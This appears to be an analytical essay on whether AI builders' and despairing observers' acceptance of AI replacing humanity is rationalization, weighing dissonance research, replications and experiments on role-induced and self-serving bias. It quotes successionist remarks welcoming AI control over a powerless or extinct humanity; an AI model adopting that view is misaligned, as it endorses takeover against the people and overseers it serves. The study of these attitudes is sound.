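# Is accepting replacement by AI a rationalization? Motives among AI builders and people who expect doom

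## Acceptance of AI replacement and the suspicion of convenience

AI replacement is an outcome in which AI systems take humanity's place and control the future, leaving humans extinct or permanently powerless. Many people who follow AI think this could happen. A smaller number also accept it, meaning they say it would be good, fine, or at least not worth resisting. Acceptance is a value judgment, separate from the forecast. A person can be certain that AI will replace humanity and loathe the prospect, or think it improbable and favor it. Successionism is the developed doctrine that AI replacement is desirable or rightful.

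Some people who say they accept replacement by AI build AI themselves or live among people who do, and critics find that suspicious. The belief that the end of human control would be all right is convenient for someone whose work might bring it about, and for someone who has lost all hope of preventing it. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, advises readers to be wary of any answer to their unease about AI that "conveniently makes you the hero". But convenience alone proves little. It suits doctors to believe that medicine works, and they have excellent reasons to believe it. Accepting replacement is a rationalization only if the convenience of the belief helped to produce it.

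### How unusual acceptance is

Most people think human extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of two American samples (185 and 251 people) and a Chinese one (143 people) about extinction within the next 100 years. Between 66% and 70% called it bad, 7% to 9% called it good, and the rest said neither. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that 78% of an earlier American sample of 183 chose "bad" when the only options were "bad" and "not bad". Participants in that study also felt strongly that humanity must prevent extinction, with an average of 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

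Acceptance is a minority view, but it is more common than critics of the AI industry sometimes imply. Between 30% and 34% of the people in the three newer samples did not call extinction bad. They came from online survey panels, and few of them can have had a large stake in AI. Some people inside the industry would therefore not call human extinction bad even if working there had never changed anyone's mind. A critic who blames the job needs further evidence, such as a higher rate of acceptance among builders than among similar people elsewhere.

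The surveys also concern a different event from the one successionists describe. Most participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone alive and caused great suffering. A successionist may picture a universe still full of minds, none of them human. An experiment by Schubert and colleagues suggests that this difference could matter a good deal. They asked British participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everybody. Among those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, only 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was the bigger loss. In a group who read that surviving humanity would go on to a very long and wonderful future, 77% thought so. How bad the last step seems depends heavily on what people think will be missing afterwards, and successionists think less will be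 missing. Two people could disagree about that without self-interest. But this difference can't fully explain the disagreement, since participants in the newer study tended to call extinction bad whether or not it involved suffering.

Public calm about AI is a separate matter. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presented a June 2026 poll of 3,008 American registered voters. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, yet only 6% of all voters named AI among their two top issues. "Don't care" is a strong reading of those numbers, since people can dread something and still rank other problems above it. When Coleman and colleagues had Americans rank eight societal issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, even though two thirds of the sample called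 extinction bad.

### Endorsement, indifference and resignation

Remarks that sound like acceptance express at least three different attitudes, and it is easy to run them together.

- **Endorsement** is the view that AI replacement would be better than continued human control. The writer Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers in San Francisco, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, about a conference guest whose real worry was that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be running the show.
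- **Indifference** is the absence of a preference either way. Another of Sun's contacts professed far more interest in what AIs will do with each other in 1,000 years than in what happens to humans next year.
- **Resignation** is the belief that nobody can prevent the outcome, together with giving up resistance to it. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that permanent rule by an AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that superintelligence was now unstoppable.

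The lab employee accepts AI replacement only in the weakest sense, believing that resistance would fail and so isn't worth attempting. The employee doesn't seem to have changed values, still ranks the outcomes much as most people would, and adds that rule by AI would at least be much better than everyone dying. Anyone who counts such people as successionists will find successionism throughout the industry. Sun distinguishes them from successionists and describes endorsement of replacement and indifference to it as niche views, less common than a general belief that the path of technology is already fixed.

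It is often hard to tell whether a remark accepts the replacement of humanity by AI. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to be saying that AI should replace humanity. The word "success" makes the post more than a forecast, but a bootloader normally stays on the disk after it has done its job, and the post leaves open what becomes of the humans. Richard Sutton, an eminent AI researcher, was clearer but conditional, saying that the disappearance of humans "would be OK" if they really were holding the universe back.

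Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label "successionism" hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who also want the biological species supplanted, but by transformed versions of themselves, with human minds merged into machines or uploaded to computers. Torres counts both groups as favouring extinction. The two groups' motives need separate treatment, because people who plan to upload themselves expect to be there afterwards. Hope of personal survival is enough to explain the uploaders' view, but it can't explain why someone would welcome a future that contains AI systems and no trace of themselves.

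### Insincerity, motive and reasons

If someone says explicitly that AI replacement would be fine, there are three possible explanations. They may not believe it, they may believe it because of a motive, such as wanting to feel good about their job, or they may believe it because of the arguments.

Some of this talk may be insincere. Sun's interviewer at 80,000 Hours suspected that much of it was posturing and edgy humour. Sun agreed that some of it is hyperbole, but thought that such jokes let people voice things they can't say outright, and that they affect behaviour. As an example, Sun said that young workers had taken jobs at AI labs because they feared landing in a "permanent underclass", a phrase that began half as a joke. This is decent evidence that people act on the underclass joke, but much weaker evidence about replacement talk, for which Sun had no comparable decisions to cite.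 The remarks about monkeys and the next 1,000 years did come up in private conversation, where there was less of an audience to shock, though Sun withheld the names, so nobody else can check with the speakers.

People can also hide their acceptance. Handing control to AI is unpopular with the public, so anyone who leads an AI company and privately favours it has a reason to keep quiet. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, makes roughly this accusation against the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had denied that he or the company supports such a handover. Williams infers the opposite from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. The inference may be wrong, and colleagues' statements are weak evidence of what he believes. The accusation is also of concealment, which is separate from self-deception,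 and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* sets out conditions under which AI systems would be acceptable as successors. These include consciousness, art and curiosity, and a society of distinct individuals rather than a single merged mind. Someone who really holds the view on those terms would abandon it on learning that the successors felt nothing. Such a belief is a reason-based conviction, meaning that the person holds it because of the arguments and would hold it even without a stake in the matter. A stake is whatever someone gains or loses, in money, career or self-respect, by holding the belief.

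The charge of rationalization concerns motive, but people often confuse it with a charge of lying. Rationalizers are sincere, would pass a lie detector test, and would feel insulted by the suggestion that their salary had anything to do with their view. Showing that AI researchers mean what they say therefore does nothing to clear them. Asking them why they believe it doesn't settle much either, since their own account of their reasons is what is in dispute. To separate motive from reasons, we can ask what the same person would believe if they had no stake in the question. Often both will play a part, and an argument may account for most of someone's confidence while a wish accounts for the rest.

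### Four terms from psychology

In motivated reasoning, a person's wish for a conclusion steers their thinking towards it, usually without their awareness. Rationalization is explaining a belief or an act with reasons that did not produce it, while believing they are one's real reasons.

Buying a car shows the difference between motivated reasoning and rationalization. Suppose a man wants an expensive car and works out whether he can afford it. If he finds that he can't, he checks the sum again and remembers some forgotten savings, but he stops checking once he finds that he can. This is motivated reasoning, because he is really working towards an answer, and a bad enough bank balance would still stop him, but he demands less of the evidence he likes. His neighbour buys the same car on impulse because a colleague has one, and afterwards sincerely explains that the family needed a bigger boot.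 This is rationalization, because the boot had no part in the purchase, and if it turned out to be small, the neighbour would give another reason, such as safety ratings.

The difference between motivated reasoning and rationalization affects whether counterarguments can change an AI researcher's mind. A researcher who reaches acceptance of AI replacement through motivated reasoning has not examined the arguments for it critically enough, but a strong counterargument might still persuade them. A rationalizer whose argument is refuted will just find another one.

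Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, or of acting against one's beliefs. The psychologist Leon Festinger, who developed the theory in the 1950s, proposed that people reduce the discomfort by changing one of the things in conflict. If the impulsive neighbour thinks of himself as careful with money, he can sell the car, decide that he was never that careful, or decide that the car was a sensible purchase. The last option is the easiest, and it leads to the talk of boots. Dissonance can therefore create the wish that steers a person's reasoning.

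System justification is a proposed tendency for people to see existing or coming social arrangements as fair and desirable, even when those arrangements disadvantage them. A standard example is a badly paid worker who defends the pay scale. A world run by AI systems would also be a social arrangement, so people who expect it might begin to find merits in it.

### Two hypotheses about motive

The accusation of convenience covers two different claims about two overlapping groups of people.

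The builder's hypothesis is that people whose income, career or standing depends on developing advanced AI come to accept AI replacement because acceptance protects their money, their career or their good opinion of themselves. This requires builders to feel some conflict first, because a researcher who thinks AI is harmless has none to relieve. Such conflict is plausible, since Sun told 80,000 Hours that it is not uncommon for lab researchers to put the chance of AI killing everybody at about 10%.

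For the hypothesis to hold, acceptance must also relieve the conflict, but other justifications can do that too. When Sun asked researchers whether building such a technology felt dissonant, the more common answers were that success would bring cures and abundance, that somebody else would build it anyway, and that a careful person inside a lab could make things go better. Some also wanted to secure their own finances. None of these answers requires anyone to stop caring whether humans survive, and all of them are easier for friends and relatives to accept. A builder who already has them has little need to accept replacement, so the hypothesis needs to explain why some builders would still turn to acceptance for comfort.

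People who already liked the idea of machine successors may have gone into AI because of it. This selection effect would make acceptance common among builders even if the job changed no one's opinion. The builder's hypothesis requires that having a stake in AI changes people's opinions. If so, acceptance should grow after people join the field or as their shareholdings grow, and it should be lower among people who know the same arguments but have no stake.

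The despairing person's hypothesis is that people who expect AI to take over no matter what they do come to accept replacement because acceptance makes the expected doom bearable. It applies to anyone with that expectation, whether or not they build AI. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes a mood like this, which it calls "doomer accelerationism". On a bad day, its adherents admit that they won't learn to control AI, can think of nothing else to do, and hope it will be for the best.

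For the hypothesis to fit, a person must expect doom first and approve of the outcome afterwards, which excludes someone who admired the machines from the start and therefore never tried to stop them. The expectation must cause distress that approval eases. Most importantly, the person's values must change. The lab employee who spoke to Teslo believed that the outcome was unstoppable and still did not prefer it, so a person can remain resigned without coming to approve. The hypothesis applies only to people who come to think "this is fine" because they believe "nobody can stop this".

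Both hypotheses can apply to one person, such as a frightened engineer with stock options, but they predict different responses when circumstances change. Suppose the engineer sells the shares and leaves the industry, still convinced that AI will take over. Acceptance should weaken if it came from money or career, but persist if it came from despair. (Self-respect is a harder case, because a former builder still has a past to justify.) Suppose instead that the engineer keeps the job and governments sign a treaty that looks capable of keeping humans in charge. Acceptance that came from despair should fade, because the future is less frightening, while acceptance that came from the salary should persist, because the salary and any effect it has on the engineer's thinking remain.

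## How building AI creates a conflict that acceptance can resolve

If working on AI changes what people think of replacement by AI, the usual proposed explanation is cognitive dissonance. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, set out the theory in a few steps and tested it in what became its best-known experiment.

### Why the easiest belief gives way

Suppose a man has publicly said the opposite of what he believes. Knowing that he said it clashes with his belief and makes him uncomfortable. Any reasons he had for saying it, such as a threat or a payment, reduce the discomfort. Festinger and Carlsmith treat the total dissonance as depending on D/(D + C), where D is the sum of everything that clashes with a given thought and C is the sum of everything that fits it. For example, if D is 3 and C is 1, the ratio is 0.75. If a larger payment for the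 same lie raises C to 9, the ratio falls to 0.25.

He can't take back what he said, and he knows how much he was paid. His private opinion is the easiest thing to change, so it shifts towards his statement.

Oddly, the theory predicts that the more someone is paid to lie, the less his own opinion will change. A large sum gives him a good reason for lying, so he can keep his opinion, but if the sum is trivial he needs another excuse.

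Festinger and Carlsmith tested this on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended that the study was over and that his usual assistant couldn't come. He offered some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been great fun. (She was in fact an undergraduate working for the researchers.) A control group only did the tasks. Afterwards an interviewer, who didn't know which group a student was in, asked how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5.

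The control group rated the tasks −0.45 on average. The students who lied for $20 rated them −0.05, which is not reliably different, but those who lied for $1 rated them +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was enough to justify lying to a stranger but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 came to believe what they had said.

The result is clever, but it rests on only 20 students per group. Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 others, seven of them from the $1 group. Two of those seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring. They are unlikely to have rated the tasks highly, so leaving them out may have raised that group's average rating.

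The prediction about money is a problem for critics of AI builders, who tend to assume that a higher salary makes a comforting belief more likely. If a researcher accepts AI replacement to protect a salary, higher pay should produce more acceptance. But if acceptance relieves dissonance, higher pay should produce less of it, because the pay is already an excuse ("anyone would have taken that job"). The builder's hypothesis covers both processes, which have opposite effects as pay rises. However, a white lie told for $20 may be a poor model for building AI. Someone who wants to be a good person may not regard any salary as a sufficient reason to risk everybody's life, in which case the money would do little to ease the conflict.

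### What survived a large replication

Later researchers mostly varied freedom of choice instead of payment. They had people write an essay against their own opinion, reminding some that they could refuse and simply telling the others to write it. People who felt free to refuse had nobody else to blame for what they wrote, so their opinions should have shifted more toward the essay's position.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) tested this with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The study was modelled on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which found a very large effect with only 10 people per group. At most of the laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for higher tuition fees. One group was told they were free to refuse, and the other was simply told to write. A third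 group was also told they were free to refuse, but wrote about other university policies.

Everyone then rated their agreement with a fee increase from 1 to 9. The average was 2.60 among students who had freely argued for it, 2.66 among those instructed to, and 2.14 among those who wrote about something else. Arguing for the increase raised agreement slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Freedom to refuse made no difference to their opinions, although the students had noticed it, rating their freedom at 6.5 out of 9 when reminded of it and 4.4 when simply instructed.

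Students who argued against their own view also reported more discomfort and more inner conflict than the group with the neutral topic, which fits the theory. But in the theory, the discomfort causes the change of opinion, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that it did. Among students who had freely argued for higher fees, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to them afterwards. A defender of the theory could answer that the students rated their opinions before their feelings, so those who had changed their minds may already have felt relieved and remembered less discomfort. That is possible, but it doesn't make the result evidence for the theory.

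Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones disputed the test itself, pointing out that the instructed students still felt moderately free and so may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that instructed groups in nine earlier experiments had felt even freer, yet the researchers had still reported support for the theory. They agree that they did not disprove dissonance theory, since they tried only one procedure. They also reviewed about 100 earlier essay experiments and found a median of 13.5 people per group, while detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology takes about 86.

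Two modest findings remain. People feel conflicted when they argue against their own opinion, and afterwards their opinion is slightly closer to what they argued. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out that self-persuasion, rather than the conflict, causes this shift. A student who spends five minutes thinking up reasons for higher fees may find that some of them are good. Similarly, AI builders make the case for their work to recruits, investors and relatives, and could persuade themselves to like where it leads without feeling conflicted. It would be harder to accuse those builders of rationalization, because they would have responded to arguments, even if one-sided ones.

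The shift was also small, at half a point out of nine. The students who had argued for higher fees still opposed them by a wide margin, and going from dreading human extinction to approving of it would be a much larger change. But they had written for only five minutes, while some builders have spent their whole careers on AI, and we can't infer from such a short exercise how much 20 years of work would change someone's views.

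### Six ways out of the builder's conflict

A builder in this conflict thinks "this may kill everyone", "I am speeding it up" and "I am a good person". These thoughts don't strictly contradict each other, but they clash for anyone who thinks good people don't hasten catastrophes. The builder can resolve the conflict by changing their conduct, revising one of the three thoughts, or deciding that what is coming isn't a catastrophe.

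| Way out | What the builder changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | Their conduct | Income, colleagues and influence, with past work still to justify |
| Lower the risk estimate | "This may kill everyone" | Ignoring or explaining away evidence they know well |
| "Better us than someone worse" | The meaning of "I am speeding it up" | Having to believe that rivals really are worse |
| "Someone else would do it" | The belief that their own work matters | Some pride in that work |
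| "I make it safer from inside" | The belief that their overall effect is harmful | Having to believe that their safety work helps |
| Accept AI replacement | The judgment that the outcome would be terrible | Loyalties to family and to humanity, and most people's good opinion |

Any of these conclusions could be correct. AI might be less dangerous than a worried researcher first thought, and a careful person inside a company might prevent a disaster.

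Jacob Coxon took the first way out in September 2026, when he quit Anthropic after three years of research on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he accused his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes former colleagues who are terrified of the systems they are building but think that less conscientious people would take over if their companies stopped.

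If staff at every leading AI company think theirs is the most trustworthy, most of them are wrong. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, jokes that people founded xAI to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. Self-interest would explain why staff favor their own company, but so would an innocent difference in knowledge, since people see their colleagues' good intentions up close and only hear about their rivals'.

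Some builders don't resolve the conflict. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon left, key staff who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Benton's former manager, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and according to Benton he means it. These staff may be relying on the thought that they do some good there, but it hasn't made them calm. Dissonance puts pressure on people to change their minds, but they can evidently withstand it for years, holding the conflicting thoughts and saying so in public while they keep working.

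### When acceptance would be worth its price

Accepting replacement by AI is a strange way for researchers to feel better about their work, because it creates new conflicts. Researchers who decide that the risk is 1% instead of 10% can tell their families so, but telling them that it would be fine for machines to replace them would cause conflict. Surveys by Coleman and colleagues found that most people call human extinction bad, so the belief can disgust strangers too. It also doesn't satisfy the researchers' own wish to stay alive.

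Accepting replacement by AI is easier for some people than for others. Someone with a low opinion of humanity gives up less, as does someone who imagines the handover happening centuries from now, when nobody they love will be alive to suffer it. A builder whose friends already talk about worthy machine successors risks little damage to their reputation, at least among those friends.

If builders generally take the easiest way out, acceptance that comes from dissonance should be rare and limited to people who meet three conditions. They must believe firmly in the risk, because anyone who can lower their estimate of it will do that first. They must feel unable to quit, whether because of money, status or an inability to imagine any other life. They must also have stopped believing the excuses about rivals and inside influence. A good candidate would be a senior researcher who expects AI to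 take over, works on making models more capable, and no longer thinks one company is more careful than another, rather than an engineer who thinks the danger is mostly hype.

Finding that pattern would still not rule out a selection effect, since people who expect AI to take over might keep building it because they already approved of that outcome. Researchers would need to know whether the conflict or the approval came first. Finding that acceptance is just as common among builders who see little danger would be more informative, because dissonance would then be a poor explanation of it.

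### What Bengio and Hinton say about themselves

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, has given the clearest first-hand account of such reasoning. In an open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, "the cognitive dissonance became too much".

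Bengio (2023) gave a more mixed explanation in an earlier account, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published on 12 August of that year. He recalled reading a draft of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of AI. He understood the argument but didn't take in what it meant for his own career, and he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He explained that most people want to see themselves as fundamentally good, and that it hurts to think they have contributed to something destructive. But he also had reasonable grounds for calm, because the AI systems of the time were much less competent than people and human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 impressed him, he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years.

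That is roughly how a person without any motive would have behaved. Bengio's wish to keep working may have slowed him down, but it did not stop him from changing his mind when the evidence changed, and we can't learn from his memory how much of the delay it caused. The later letter, which puts more blame on motive, is also an appeal to staff who care about safety to quit, and a confession of self-deception strengthens that appeal. The confession could still be true, but the 2023 version is closer to the events and gives the ordinary reasons proper weight.

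Changing his mind was painful for Bengio, who told Time in late August 2023 that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realize that work he had thought good for humanity might be catastrophic. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would really like someone to convince him that there was no need to worry. He still believed there was, so people don't always come to believe what they strongly want to be true.

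Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the same technology, dealt with the conflict differently. He told the New York Times, "I console myself with the normal excuse", namely that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't (quoted in Fortune, 1 May 2023). Someone who is fully rationalizing believes the excuse is the real reason. Hinton called it an excuse even as he used it, so it can't have fooled him completely.

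He was also less contrite than that quotation suggests. When Lazarus interviewed him for *The Spectator*, Hinton brought up the same excuse but said he didn't really have regrets, and that until very recently the benefits of AI had looked great. If he saw little danger while doing the work, he had little conflict to resolve at the time, and the excuse came afterwards, when he needed to live with what he had done.

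Both men describe easier ways to resolve the conflict, by believing that the risk is far off, that others will fix it, or that somebody else would have built AI anyway. Neither describes coming to think that AI replacement would be acceptable. Bengio wrote that he found it unbearable to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance. His testimony is good evidence that a researcher's attachment to the work can affect how dangerous AI seems to them, but not that it can make the end of human control look good.

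### How a comforting idea could spread

Jan Kulveit tried to close that gap in October 2025 in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He begins with five tensions that AI creates. Builders want to see themselves as heroes, but they are speeding up AI development despite knowing the arguments that AI could escape human control. People are sad about becoming obsolete. They dread a catastrophe that could leave the future without any value. They want to be on the winning side of history. And centuries of experience have taught them that technology generally makes life better, which conflicts with warnings that AI may not.

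Kulveit then explains how ideas spread through a population. People constantly recombine ideas, and most of the combinations don't spread, but one that relieves a widespread tension gets repeated whether or not it is true. Successionism offers a lot of relief at once, because builders who accept it can believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Its ingredients already existed: contempt for humanity, concern for the moral standing of AI systems, the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children", and the belief that nobody can stop progress.

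On this account, one person may reach successionism through argument, and others may adopt it because it relieves a guilty conscience, without having to invent a philosophy themselves. As more of them do, the view becomes more respectable, which makes it easier for the next builder to accept. Kulveit himself calls successionism a less common outcome than the belief that the risk is low, that the good guys should build advanced AI first, or that safety work requires being close to AI development. That is what one would expect if successionism is harder to accept than those beliefs.

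Testimony from Bengio and others supports the claim that some builders feel torn. Kulveit's quotations from Moravec and other writers show that the ideas are circulating, but not why anyone believes them. His central claim, that successionism spreads because it relieves tension, is a conjecture. He offers no data for it, and the theory of dissonance he relies on has the patchy experimental record described above. He also suggests that the pressure grows as powerful AI gets nearer, and that it is strongest among people socially close to those who build it. Surveys could check that, though higher acceptance in that group might just mean that its members hear the arguments more often.

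Quitting could produce a similar pattern without changing anyone's mind. If the most troubled people leave, as Coxon and Benton did, the remaining employees will be more comfortable with the work on average. A researcher who surveyed the same company in two different years could easily mistake the departures for a change in employees' views. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he leaves aside whether it is true. Some of his readers object that he is psychologizing his opponents.

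### Builders who feel no conflict

Kulveit's account depends on builders being uneasy, and many may not be. He says that most people who work on making AI more capable are familiar with the basic arguments about risk. But people can know an argument without believing it, and Bengio knew Russell's for years with a clear conscience. Alberto describes two kinds of people inside AI companies. Some would rather be doing anything else but think that AI will kill everyone if they don't work on it. Others can't imagine better work and think that AI will save everyone because of them. He thinks the worried group is the majority, though he gives no count, and the cheerful group is a problem for dissonance theory.

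Optimistic builders feel no conflict, and have no guilt to relieve, because they have faith in progress. They believe that technology has made life better for centuries, that AI is more of the same, and that the warnings sound like every earlier panic. If they also accept replacement by AI, it may be because they have always thought that more intelligence is better and don't much mind whose it is. That belief might be badly mistaken, but they wouldn't hold it because of dissonance.

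A dissonance theorist can always reply that contented builders resolved the conflict long ago. Distressed and contented builders then both count as confirming the theory. Sleegers and colleagues make the same complaint about dissonance research in general. People can reduce dissonance in so many ways that a researcher who fails to find one can suppose they used another.

To settle this, researchers could question graduate students, before they have anything to justify, about the risk from AI, their own unease and how bad replacement would be. They could repeat the questions every year with all of them, including those who join AI companies, those who take other jobs and those who quit. If dissonance produces acceptance, unease should come first, followed by approval, and the unease should then fade. If a selection effect explains the acceptance, the approval should be there from the start.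 Cheerful believers in progress should never show the unease.

An experiment could test the cause more directly. Researchers could give a group of builders strong new evidence of danger and remind them of their own part in it. Half would then read a persuasive case that careful insiders make AI safer, and everyone would say how bad AI replacement would be. If accepting replacement is a way to resolve the conflict, the builders who read the case should accept replacement less, because the case gives them an easier way to do so. Someone who accepts replacement because of arguments about machine consciousness would have no reason to answer differently after reading the case. But detecting an effect as small as the one in the tuition-fee study would take about 230 builders in each half, all willing to say what they really think.

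## What experiments show about how money and roles change beliefs

AI builders chose their jobs, so their opinions may have come before the jobs. Experiments can rule out this explanation by assigning a stake at random. People with and without the stake then start out with the same opinions on average, so a reliable difference afterwards must come from the stake. Nobody assigns careers at AI companies at random, but researchers have randomly assigned smaller stakes, such as one side of a lawsuit, a position in a debate or an investment whose losses fall on somebody else.

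### Having a side while reading the evidence

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had 94 people read the same file on a collision between a motorcycle and a car, then bargain in pairs over the compensation. Some learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the file, and the rest learned after reading it but before bargaining. The groups therefore differed only in whether they had a side while reading.

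Knowing their roles from the start made pairs disagree more about what a fair settlement would be, by about 1.1 standard deviations, and about what a judge would award, by about 0.9. It also made them less likely to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found differences in the same direction but substantially smaller, at about 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that self-serving bias comes from evaluating information selectively. If so, an AI researcher who worked through the arguments about AI risk as a student, before any job offer, should have some protection from the bias, and more than one who first heard them from colleagues at an AI company.

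Lawyers have to argue for a side and also tell the client honestly whether it will win. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) tested 391 law students in a class exercise on a real insider-trading case. Each student argued for the government or the defendant, or played a judge, and then predicted who would win in the Supreme Court. More than 50% of the government's advocates predicted a government win, while fewer than 20% of the defendant's advocates did. The judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less.

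In one semester the students learned their roles five days ahead, and they were, if anything, less biased than students in other semesters. This weakly suggests that such a bias forms quickly and then stops growing, which would matter for estimating how 20 years at an AI company affects a person's beliefs. But that class also received much longer reading materials, which may explain the difference.

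Spamann reminded some students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but this made no detectable difference. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a similar result. Simon, Stenstrom and Read asked people to investigate a cheating case for either a university or the accused student, and the investigators leaned towards their own side even though they had been told to be fair and objective. But according to Spamann, a 1997 experiment eliminated the bias with a more demanding exercise, in which bargainers wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

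None of this is clearly motivated reasoning. Spamann's students gained nothing by predicting wrongly, and they answered an anonymous survey after the argument was over. Spamann points out that in other experiments the bias persisted after the role, and any motive to distort, had ended. Another possible explanation is that people assemble evidence into a coherent story and keep believing it after they stop needing it. An AI builder could lean towards the company's view in the same way, without wanting it to be true. The belief would be just as distorted, but it wouldn't be a comforting rationalization.

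### Debaters and their donations

Laboratory tasks are short and often artificial, so Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (*Self-Persuasion*, 2021) studied debaters at four international competitions. The competitions assign sides at random, and the debaters badly want to win. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 topics, such as the free movement of people within the European Union. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, and answered the questions just before they spoke, with prizes for accuracy.

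Before the debates, the two sides came to differ by 7 percentage points in how likely they thought it was that factual statements convenient for one side were true. They also differed by 6 points in how likely they thought teams arguing for the motion were to win in other rooms. Hearing the opposing case for an hour didn't reliably close either gap, although the debaters could list more of the other side's arguments afterwards. The next day, the factual gap was still about 80% as large as it had been after the debate.

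The two gaps were 0.26 and 0.23 standard deviations. Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven earlier laboratory studies, which averaged 0.87. To explain the difference, they suggest that journals may have favoured striking results and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people persuade themselves easily.

The debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the topic, such as a group campaigning for free movement. This comes closer to measuring what people value. Before the debate, being assigned a side shifted donations by a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. After the debate, the shift was a fifth of a step, which was statistically reliable but still tiny. The debaters' own politics had a larger effect before the debate, almost two fifths of a step.

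Acceptance of AI replacement is a value judgment, so the donations are a better guide to it than the factual questions. They suggest that an assigned side changes what people think is true more easily than what they care about. This evidence is limited, because the donation question came last and was the most complicated, and debaters at the online competitions, where supervision was looser, may not have given it much attention. At the two in-person competitions, the shift before the debate was larger, at more than a quarter of a step.

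### Commissions and other people's losses

Money can distort advice that the adviser sincerely believes. Schwardmann and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on financial advice. Chen and Gesche found that a commission for recommending an investment made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose that investment for themselves. Gneezy and colleagues recruited 900 people online and told them about a commission either before or after they reviewed the investments. The share who thought the client would prefer the investment that paid the commission differed by 34 percentage points between the two groups. As with the bargainers, it mattered whether people knew their stake when they looked at the evidence.

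AI builders' incentives differ from a commission because the builders stand to gain if AI goes well, while other people would bear most of the losses if it goes badly. In *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2023) recreated that arrangement in a Berlin laboratory with 286 people. In each round, investors had 8 euros and saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, too briefly to count them. An investment would succeed if there were more red dots than blue. The investors estimated the chance of success and then decided how much to invest. If the investment succeeded, they earned 75% of the amount they had put in. If it failed, that amount was lost.

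Investors bore the whole loss in one version and a quarter of it in another, where a stranger bore the rest. They rated their chances 3 to 4 points higher when a stranger would bear most of the loss. The same people played both versions and saw the same numbers of red dots in different patterns, so the comparison doesn't suffer from selection effects.

They also invested about 12 percentage points more of their money, partly because failure now cost them less. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues estimated that each extra point of confidence raised investment by about 1.1 points, so the 3.7 points of extra confidence account for about 4 of the 12 points. Optimism therefore explains roughly a third of the extra risk, and the changed incentives explain the rest.

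In a third version of the experiment, the investor again bore only a quarter of any loss, but nobody bore the rest. The extra optimism disappeared. Limiting investors' own losses made them more optimistic only when someone else bore the rest, which suggests that they were protecting their view of themselves as decent people.

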